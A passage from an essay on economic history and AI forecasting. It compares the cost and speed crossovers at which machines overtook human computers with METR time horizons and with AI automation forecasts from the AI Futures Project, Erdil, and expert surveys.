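power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

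The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the person with a pencil, this is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds. A machine with the same memory and word length that took 1.6 seconds would be ten times as powerful. The numerator increases with the length of the numbers handled and how many can be stored.

To get a cost, Nordhaus spread each machine's price over its life, with 10% interest and 10% depreciation a year, and added an estimate of running costs. He assumed that every machine worked 2,000 hours a year. These are his medians for each period:

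| Period | Speed | Cost of a million units of work, 2006 dollars | The same cost in hours of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil and paper | 1 | 458 | 278 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 | 53 |
| 1900–39 | 18 | 92 | 31 |
| 1940–49 | 1,670 | 26 | 3.2 |
| 1950–59 | 118,000 | 0.76 | 0.071 |
| 1960–69 | 2.9 million | 0.034 | 0.0027 |

A unit is the work a person with a pencil does in one second, so a million units take that person 278 hours. Nordhaus's table lists $76.40 for the 1950s, but his growth rates fit only $0.764, so the decimal point is evidently misplaced.

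The last column is more useful for choosing between a machine and a human staff, because wages rose over the period. A human computer of the 1930s had a desk calculator, and so belongs with the machines of 1900–39 rather than in the top row. Measured in wages, a unit of work on the median machine of the 1940s cost about a tenth as much as on those earlier machines, and on the median machine of the 1950s about 1/440 as much.

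A skilled person could also be much faster than the baseline. Nordhaus reports a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus champion and the US Army's most expert electric-calculator operator in Japan. Adding columns of 50 numbers took the champion 75 seconds on average and the operator 120, and the champion won four of the five events. But from Japanese licensing tests, Nordhaus estimated that the lowest grade of licensed abacus user was only about 10% faster than someone with a pencil. Whether a desk calculator was faster than an abacus still depended on the abacus user's skill in 1946, the year of the ENIAC's public demonstration.

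The trend broke during the Second World War. In Nordhaus's statistical model, the cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, which is too little to distinguish from no change. From 1945 to 1955 it fell by about 36% a year. (Nordhaus gives this as 45% because he uses logarithmic rates.) The model fits best with the break in 1944, but the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

Figures from Los Alamos support a steep decline in the cost of computing after the break. Lazarus and colleagues estimated that the Cray-1, a supercomputer the laboratory had acquired by 1978, cost about ten times as much as the ENIAC and produced results 100,000 times as fast. By that estimate, each result became about 10,000 times cheaper in about 30 years, a fall of 26% a year before adjusting for inflation. Nordhaus's inflation-adjusted rate for 1945 to 1980 is 31%. Coyle and Hampton (2023) report in *Twenty-first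 century progress in computing* that the decline continued into this century but has slowed since the mid-2010s.

Comrie's card machines and Aberdeen's analyzer both overtook people at particular calculations well before 1944, so a forecaster who waited for the price of computing to start falling quickly would have missed both crossovers.

### What the index leaves out

Nordhaus excluded software and the equipment for getting data in and out, so his costs omit most programming. He also left out the labour of checking results. He assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, but a machine that stood idle for half of those hours would cost nearly twice as much per hour of work.

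The data have weaknesses too. Estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three, and Nordhaus warns of large errors in the estimates for years before 1945. For 1945 to 1966 he drew partly on a study by Kenneth Knight. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) notes that Knight never explained where his cost figures came from, and suggests that makers who rented out their machines could be very flexible about the price.

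These omissions have little effect on a trend in which costs fell by a factor of trillions. Nordhaus tested the long chain of estimates by having a modern computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion in the index. But the omissions can easily move the date of a cost crossover, because the two costs are close then. If a machine's arithmetic costs half as much as a person's, but programming and checking triple the machine's total, the person is still cheaper.

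Max Newman, the mathematician who started the Manchester computer project, explained on BBC radio in 1951 why programming was important. Jones (2004) quotes his argument in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. If a machine needed 100,000 instructions to do 100,000 operations, somebody would have to punch them all into tape, and could just as usefully do the sums with a pencil. Computers avoid this by repeating instructions. A person can write a loop of only 200 instructions, and the computer can run it 500 times to do 100,000 operations. Jones adds that even a program with no loops could be worth writing if people used it on many sets of data.

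### A human computer and an IBM 701

The 701 was the first scientific computer IBM made in quantity. Douglas Aircraft paid $17,220 a month for one, according to BRL's Army survey, *IBM 701* (1961). Strickland writes in *IBM Rental Practice* that the monthly rent for a later model covered 176 hours, or one shift. If the 701's terms were the same, Douglas paid about $98 an hour.

Langley offered Dorothy Vaughan $2,000 a year during the war, according to Physics Today's *What it took to be a NASA computer*, or $1 an hour over 2,000 working hours. The estimate used for Langley's relay calculator was that a person with a desk calculator took about 8 seconds per operation, whereas the IBM 701 took 456 millionths of a second to multiply.

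| | Human computer | IBM 701 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $1.00 | $97.84 |
| Time for 1,000 multiplications | 2.2 hours | 0.46 seconds |
| Cost of 1,000 multiplications | $2.22 | 1.2 cents |

The machine's arithmetic was about 180 times cheaper than arithmetic by hand, but this figure overstates its advantage. One of Douglas's sites used nine people, including six analysts, for a single shift. Assuming they cost $3 an hour each, the machine's total hourly cost rises to about $125. Lockheed's two 701s spent 74% and 80% of their time on production, so an hour of useful work cost perhaps $166. The machine also had to fetch numbers, add and count its loops. If each multiplication needed ten such instructions, 1,000 multiplications would cost about 5 cents, still about 45 times cheaper.

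The wage figure is from the 1940s and the rent figure is from the 1950s. A wage of $2 an hour would double the machine's advantage, as would having people do every calculation twice as a check.

The cost of programming changes the result for small jobs. Suppose that writing a program takes two weeks at $3 an hour and testing it takes two hours on the machine. This comes to about $570 before the first useful answer. By the same break-even reasoning as for the ENIAC, a job needs about 264,000 multiplications to recover that cost. One person would take almost 15 weeks to do that many by hand. On these figures, a human computer would be cheaper for any shorter job unless a suitable program already existed.

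An organization also had to pay the rent whether or not it had enough work. For the price of one 701, it could have paid about 100 human computers at Vaughan's starting salary. Smaller machines were within reach of many more offices, as figures from BRL, BRL's *IBM 604* (1961) and the Computer History Museum show:

| Machine | Monthly rent | Human computers for the same money | Number made |
|---|---|---|---|
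| IBM 701 | $17,220 | 103 | Over 18 |
| IBM 650, a smaller stored-program computer | Under $4,000 | Under 24 | Nearly 2,000 |
| IBM 604, an electronic calculating punch | About $550 | 3 | Over 2,993 |

Many offices probably reached the cost crossover with a machine like the 604. The 604 was far slower than the 701, but it had to replace only three or four people to cover its rent.

### How hand and machine work could grow together

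Cheaper calculation made new problems worth solving. U.S. Army Ordnance reports that Americans invested $10 million a year in computing equipment in 1953, $100 million in 1956 and more than $1 billion by 1961. At Nordhaus's rates, a dollar bought about 30 times as much computing in 1961 as in 1953. If both estimates are right, the computing power people bought each year grew about 3,000-fold.

Los Alamos tried to double its computing capacity every two years and succeeded from 1952 until about 1970, a roughly 500-fold increase. A type of implosion calculation that had taken the MANIAC a few days took a few hours on the laboratory's machines of the 1970s. The laboratory could have done its old work with much less equipment, but it kept buying more because its scientists kept finding larger problems to solve.

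When demand grows this fast, faster machines need not reduce hand work. Suppose machines do 90 of an office's 100 jobs and people do 10. If machine output then rises tenfold, to 900, and demand rises elevenfold, to 1,100, people have 200 jobs to do, twenty times as many as before. Even if machines had done all 100 jobs at the start, they would now do 1,000, leaving 100 for people.

Hand work can also grow when demand rises much more slowly than machine output. It grows whenever the number of extra jobs is greater than the number of extra jobs the machines can do, so it matters how much the machines were doing to begin with:

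| Machine jobs at first, out of 100 | Machine jobs after a tenfold increase | Hand work grows if total demand rises more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1.45 times |
| 50 | 500 | 5.5 times |
| 90 | 900 | 9.1 times |

An office that has just bought its first machine can therefore still hire more human computers if demand rises modestly. Aberdeen was probably in a similar position early in the war, when the Army was adding both staff and analyzer capacity. Once machines do most of the work, the same improvement in the machines leaves people with less to do unless demand grows enormously.

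The arithmetic wrongly treats every job as worth doing at any price. An engineer who would pay 5 cents for a calculation by machine may not pay $2.22 for it by hand. The leftover jobs create work for people only if customers will pay the higher price, as the Army would in wartime, or if machines cannot do them. Langley's wind-tunnel film, for example, grew with testing and still needed human readers. Many of the other new problems would have gone unsolved without machines.

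### Forecasts that a few machines would be enough

Some experts expected demand to stay small. The best-known remark comes from Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist who had built Britain's first differential analyzers. In a 1969 lecture, Lord Bowden recalled asking Hartree for advice after joining the computer maker Ferranti in 1950. Hartree reportedly thought the three machines then under construction, at Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need (transcribed in Landau, 2008, *Three digital computers*).

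The wording of Hartree's remark varies. Aldermary's *Vannevar Bush, Douglas Hartree, Jack Howlett* gives a fuller text, in which he adds that nobody else would need a machine or be able to afford one. The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* includes one more machine for Scotland, which is presumably why the editor of Resurrection (2009), a computer history bulletin, puts the number at four. No version was written down at the time, but Bowden said that Hartree used to tell the story against himself, so Hartree probably did say something like it.

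Hartree had taken a broader view a few years earlier. In 1946 Charles Darwin, the head of the National Physical Laboratory and grandson of the naturalist, opposed paying for a computer at Manchester because he thought his laboratory's machine would be enough for the whole country. *Resurrection* reports that Hartree supported the Manchester machine and won. That October he told an audience at Cambridge that many economic, medical and sociological problems needed too much computing for anyone to tackle. Darwin's forecast is therefore better documented than Hartree's. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* also reports that Turing's employers expected one machine to serve the country.

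Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's Computation Laboratory, supposedly said that the United States would need only eight or ten computers, or in some versions six or fewer. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents showing that Aiken did once say one or two would be enough, but for a special kind of use rather than for the whole country's needs. A similar remark about five computers, usually attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM in 1943, has even weaker support, and Landau calls both the source and the date unlikely.

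These forecasts were more reasonable than they now sound. At 360 multiplications a second, the ENIAC could multiply as fast as about 2,900 people with desk calculators. The staffs in New York, Aberdeen, Langley and Los Alamos together numbered about 1,075 at most. Anyone who divided the existing work by the speed of the new machines would have concluded that a few would be enough. But the forecasters wrongly assumed that cheaper computing would not create more work.

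By the mid-1960s the United States had about 16,000 computers, according to The American Interest, which gives no source for the number. This is 1,600 times the highest figure in the popular versions of Aiken's remark. But many of these machines did payrolls, billing and stock control, which Aiken and Hartree don't seem to have been counting, so their forecasts of scientific demand were off by a smaller factor. Several British universities each had a large computer by then, although Sanders (1964), in *Memorandum to the Prime Minister on British Computing*, complained that Britain had fallen vastly behind America during the 1950s.

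Manufacturers made large forecasting errors even with orders to guide them. History of Computer Communications reports that IBM's planners thought they could find customers for 30 machines of the type that became the 701. BRL lists "over 18" as produced, so this forecast was probably too high, though many customers soon moved to the improved 704. For the 650, IBM forecast 50 sales and built nearly 2,000. Its planners were reasonably accurate about laboratories that could afford $17,000 a month, but greatly underestimated how many organizations would want a computer at less than a quarter of that price.

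Forecasts of how many computers people would buy were far too low, but a 1964 forecast of how quickly machines would displace workers was too high. In it, a group of 35 activists, academics and technologists warned President Johnson that automation was leaving a growing number of people with no place in the labour force. Two years later a national commission rejected the idea that the economy was about to be transformed. It had surveyed the 36 largest industries and found 16 where it expected no automation in the next ten years, The American Interest reports.

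### Who is missing from the five cases

The five cases are a poor sample of places where people computed for a living. Four are mainly American, and most depended on military money or equipment. The weather forecasters used an Army machine and Navy funds, and the Nautical Almanac Office calculated tables for navigators. These organizations needed unusual amounts of arithmetic and could often get machines while they were still expensive. Their speed crossovers probably came earlier than those of an ordinary engineering firm or a small observatory, and cost probably mattered less to them.

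In commerce, machines had taken over much of the adding long before. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers had made about 910,000 calculating machines by 1920, almost all of them after 1900. In a test that the Burroughs company published in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half by machine. Burroughs had a reason to choose a slow clerk, because it was selling the machine, but the number of buyers suggests that the saving was real. *Military Roots* describes how the new social security system created a large civilian demand for punched-card machines in the 1930s. In a sample of banks, insurers and government record offices, several crossovers might come decades earlier than in the cases here.

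The documented cases are also biased towards famous machines. Los Alamos, Aberdeen and Langley wrote official histories, and researchers interviewed their former staff because of the bomb, the ENIAC and the space programme. Almost nobody has written about the offices that rented some 3,000 IBM 604s, where the typical human computer was more likely to encounter an electronic machine. Records of failures are probably rarer still, because a company that rented a machine, found no use for it and went back to desk calculators had little reason to keep the paperwork.

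## What crossover dates in AI forecasts measure

The computing experts who thought a few machines would serve a whole country were forecasting demand. The best-known AI forecasts are mostly about ability. They estimate when a machine could do an expert's work, but not how much of that work people will hand over. Forecasters also choose different milestones, so two people whose dates are years apart may disagree less than they seem to.

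### METR's time horizon

Many of these forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an AI model's 50% time horizon. METR pays contractors to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The contractors have, on average, about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. METR then runs the model on each task six times and fits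 a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

The curve is logistic, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same number. If that number is 2 and the horizon is 27 hours, the curve looks like this:

| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
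|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 27 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 13½ hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 6¾ hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |

The curve's steepness differs between models, so these figures are only illustrative. But on any such curve, the horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises.

A 50% chance is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, repeated attempts would solve at most about two-thirds of the tasks, and someone would still have to identify the successful ones.

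The latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours on the old ones unreliable.

The two figures are fairly consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over about 20 months is one every 4.2 months. The small difference from 3.6 months could come from the change of tasks or from faster recent progress.

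METR also tested models on work that software cannot easily check. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. A 27-hour horizon on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on a 27-hour task whose result only an experienced person can judge.

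### How good the human times are

METR's human baseline is better documented than the ENIAC's, but it still has several weaknesses.

METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the contractors know nothing about a task beforehand, whereas an employee usually knows the project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

The human times for long tasks are also mostly estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the test set at the start of the year had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which had measured human times. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over $1 million. At the same rate, 50 month-long tasks would take about 16,700 hours and cost more than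 $5 million. The human baseline therefore becomes harder to measure as the machines improve. Aberdeen did not have this problem, because a person needed at most a few days to compute a trajectory.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much errors in the human times matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people who failed, which makes tasks look easier than they are. Counting those failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same.

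METR would have underestimated the growth rate if it gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those people would have finished quickly, making the tasks look shorter than they are, so recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the easier range between about 2023 and early 2025, so part of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looked. This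 criticism barely affects the growth from one hour to 27 hours, which came later.

### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at the same rate. With a 2,000-hour working year, a month of work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the present horizon of 27 hours. Reaching it would take about 2.6 doublings (log₂ 6.2). At 3.6 months per doubling, a public model would have a one-month horizon in nine to ten months, around September 2027.

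The answer depends on which period sets the trend. METR calculated several doubling times in January 2026:

| Doubling time | Based on | Months from 27 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 17 | April 2028 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 11 | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 report | 9½ | September 2027 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 7½ | July 2027 |

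The slowest and fastest rates put the date only about nine months apart, because the target is so close. What the forecaster requires of the machine can matter more. If a task must be k times as long, the date moves by

delay in months = 3.6 × log₂(k)

Multiplying the requirement by five therefore costs about eight months. The same formula works for any requirement that amounts to a longer horizon:

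| Stricter requirement | k | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A month of work by an employee who needs a third of a contractor's time | 3 | 6 months |
| Success on 80% of tasks, using the illustrative curve | 4 | 7 months |
| Both | 12 | 13 months |
| Success on 99% of tasks, using the same curve | 99 | 24 months |

On this reasoning, even severe objections would delay the crossover date only slightly. If the time horizon exaggerates AI's real ability by a factor of 30, the crossover would come about 18 months later.

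The delays would be shorter still if the doubling time itself kept falling. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the next would take 3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92, and infinitely many doublings would take 3.6 ÷ 0.1, or 36 months. The horizon would then become infinite in November 2029. Nobody should take that date literally. But a long-range forecast can depend heavily on a small change in the growth rate, and a few years of data can hardly confirm or rule out such a change.

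It is also unclear how long a horizon a machine would need to replace a person. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for full automation of coding from three years to one. At the present rate of horizon growth, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by almost six months. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to full automation, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

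### Reliability in everyday work

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success, but not at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A model with a true success rate of 99% would typically fail zero, one or two tasks out of 100, so a single faulty task could double its apparent failure rate. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

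The writer Ramez Naam disputes that the tests reflect ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimated that the best models of September 2026 had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. He found that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

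The gap of 133 times is probably too large. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than from a METR measurement. METR's best figure in November was about the same length but at 50% success, so its figure at 80% success must be shorter. On the illustrative curve, it would be about 7 hours, which is 34 times OpenAI's figure. Naam's comparison of the same models on both measures gives a similar ratio, 33.

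Even a 34-fold gap is large, but some of it may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of real requests were impossible or too vague, no model could reach 80%. METR's tasks, by contrast, all have clear instructions and a definite test of success.

The formula gives a delay of 18 months for this gap. But Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend. If so, the gap is widening, and the formula underestimates the delay because it assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate.

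### What longer horizons may not fix

The formula applies only to obstacles that shrink as the horizon grows. A longer horizon might improve reliability, for example, but it would not necessarily reduce the time people spend preparing and checking the work.

An engineer who can finish a job in 15 hours might need 4 hours to describe it to an AI system and 12 hours to check the result. Delegating the job then takes 16 hours even if the system does its part instantly. The system passed the engineer in speed long ago, but delegating will not save time unless describing and checking take less than 15 hours in total. The ENIAC's rewiring in 1948 shows that changing how people use a machine can reduce this time. It made set-up quicker, although it slowed the arithmetic.

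Better models may need shorter instructions and make fewer mistakes. But how much checking people do also depends on how much they trust the model, and trust requires a record of good results on similar work. A person who is legally responsible for the result may have to check it anyway. Doubling the time horizon does not automatically halve the time people spend writing instructions and checking results, and nobody has measured a trend in that time that could be extrapolated.

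Demand is even less related to the horizon, just as no one could have predicted from the speed of table making that people would stop needing printed tables.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. The group defines its main milestones by the choices a company would make. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

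Such a preference is different from a staffing crossover, because no real company has to choose. If the wartime Army had been forced to give up either Aberdeen's human computers or its faster analyzers, it would presumably have kept the analyzers and their operators. But it kept both and went on hiring. An AI company could likewise pass either milestone while employing more people than ever.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR sooner than any of his colleagues did, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. The group describes TED-AI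 as able to automate all white-collar work.

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. Even in their most aggressive forecast in August, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

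They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Start from METR's estimate and allow for further automation | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect on software research per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
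| Extend the staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The first method gives a later date if the forecasters also assume that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, since the effect would then have grown more slowly. Most of the other methods leave out how automated research could speed up further automation, so the group thinks those methods' dates could be too late. Self-reports could lead to dates that are too early if staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

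The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence, which comes largely from one company over a few months. The bottom of METR's range implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2 times (1.3 to the power of 0.8). That would mean almost no change since May, if the May figure is right, and would give little reason to expect SAR within a year. Outsiders also cannot examine most of the important evidence. METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

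Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their earlier forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, however, the estimated speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Which of these is more informative about AI progress depends on how much the speed-up compounds.

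Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) This is a reason to take an early date seriously, but it is weaker evidence against bottlenecks that would appear only once AI did nearly all the research, because no company had reached that point.

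The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had also changed his mind. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include METR's assessment and AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers. He extends the forecast from AI research to every other field by argument rather than from a trend, reasoning that automated researchers would compress many years of progress into one.

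### Erdil's later dates

Later in November, Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

Comparing 2027 with 2040 exaggerates the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, because the two dates are for different events. Both estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that either probability was high enough to require serious planning.

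Full automation presumably includes physical work, which could by itself explain many of the extra years. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed, but plumbing and surgery are much harder. In 2025, Erdil also publicly gave reasons to doubt that automated research would accelerate without limit. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so adding more researchers eventually achieves little if the supply of chips stays the same. Replacing workers throughout the economy would also require abilities that models lacked, such as completing long projects, and Erdil expected progress on these to depend on years of growth in computing power.

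The disagreement therefore depends on whether better AI researchers can substitute for chips, machines and experience in the world outside the laboratory. Time horizons can't answer this, because they measure how a model performs on tasks that come with everything it needs. METR has found no bottlenecks so far, which favours Kokotajlo's view, but only for AI research, while Erdil's date is for the whole economy.

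### Two questions and a gap of 69 years

In expert surveys, a smaller difference in wording produces an even larger gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For a separate question about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116.

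The dates ought to be close. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do all the tasks in every job. The second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, unless combining the tasks is very difficult in itself. The instructions also told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

One likely explanation is that the word "occupation" made respondents think about adoption anyway, because it brings to mind employers, customers and unions, whereas "task" suggests a test that a machine can pass. They may also have thought of jobs, such as nursing or teaching, that they found hard to imagine without people. But a 69-year gap would be much longer than any between the speed and staffing crossovers of human computers, so the wording probably had a large effect of its own.

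A similar survey the year before had given 2060 and 2164, so the two dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier in one year. When the researchers answered in 2023, the leading model was GPT-4, whose time horizon METR later put at about four minutes. The current time horizon of 27 hours is roughly 400 times as long, though it was measured on different tasks. The answers are now dated, but the survey is still useful evidence that a forecast about tasks cannot substitute for one about jobs.

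### Which crossover each forecast concerns

The forecasts can now be set against the five crossovers:

| Milestone | What has to be true | Nearest crossover |
|---|---|---|
| One-month time horizon | A model succeeds on half of month-long test tasks | None |
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose its engineers than its AI | Workload, as a hypothetical choice |
| SAR | A company would rather have AI researchers than the world's best people without AI | Workload, as a hypothetical choice |
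| TED-AI | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Whole-job, if set-up and checking count |
| Every task, in the 2023 survey | Machines could do each task better and more cheaply | Whole-job and cost |
| Every occupation, in the 2023 survey | Machines could do each job better and more cheaply | Whole-job and cost |
| Erdil's full automation | Machines can do, or actually do, all work | Whole-job or staffing, depending on the meaning |

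The time horizon matches none of the five because it measures whether a machine can do the task at all. This question rarely arises in the history of human computers, because a working adding machine always added correctly. The closest parallel is weather forecasting, where machines could finish their calculations on time several years before their forecasts were any good.

The table omits speed because AI is already faster than people on many tasks. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

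None of the milestones clearly requires an employer to close a department. Someone who reads "AI will surpass the best researchers in 2027" as a forecast of dismissals in 2027 has added a second forecast about what employers will do, and the original forecast doesn't include a date for that.

### What a checkable forecast must state

In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the prediction was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median.

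It is still hard to tell whether the forecast was right, because METR had changed the tasks. The 12-hour estimate also had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. A forecaster who relies on someone else's test should say how the forecast will be judged if the test changes, for example by accepting only results on the original tasks or naming a person to decide.

A forecast that machines will match or replace experts needs more detail than a forecast of a test score. Besides a date and a probability, it should state six things:

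- The task: which jobs count, and who chooses the sample. A forecaster who picks the jobs afterwards can make almost any result come out right.
- The human baseline: whether the machine has to beat a contractor new to the project, an experienced employee or the best person in the world, and which tools that person may use.
- Reliability: the share of jobs that the machine must complete acceptably, and how bad the failures may be.
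- Set-up and checking: how much human time counts towards the machine's total.
- Cost: whether the price includes failed attempts and the people who supervise the machine, as well as computing.
- Adoption: whether it is enough that the machine could do the work, or whether employers must use it for a stated share of jobs or close the department.

Erdil's prediction that AI will beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027 meets part of this standard. Anyone can list the games, and most have a clear ending. But the prediction leaves open how many attempts the system gets, whether it may practise first, and whether failing at one obscure game among thousands would count against the forecast.

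A complete forecast might concern a software company that randomly selects 200 repair jobs from those its engineers would expect to finish in 30 to 50 hours. The engineers do half and an AI system does the other half. The forecaster gives a 70% chance that, by December 2027, the AI system's 100 repairs will meet all three of these conditions: customers accept at least 90 of them, engineers spend no more than 5 hours on each giving instructions and checking the work, and the total cost is less than half that of the engineers' repairs. In a separate forecast, the chance is 30% that the company will use the system for most such jobs by then, and 5% that it will have closed its repair team.

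## How far the comparison with AI holds

Programming is the best field for testing whether AI is following the path of the machines that overtook human computers. Programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, and their tools record separately when they write, review and release code.

### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They tracked commits, which are small sets of saved changes; pull requests, which are requests for colleagues to review changes and add them to a project; and releases, which package the project for users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

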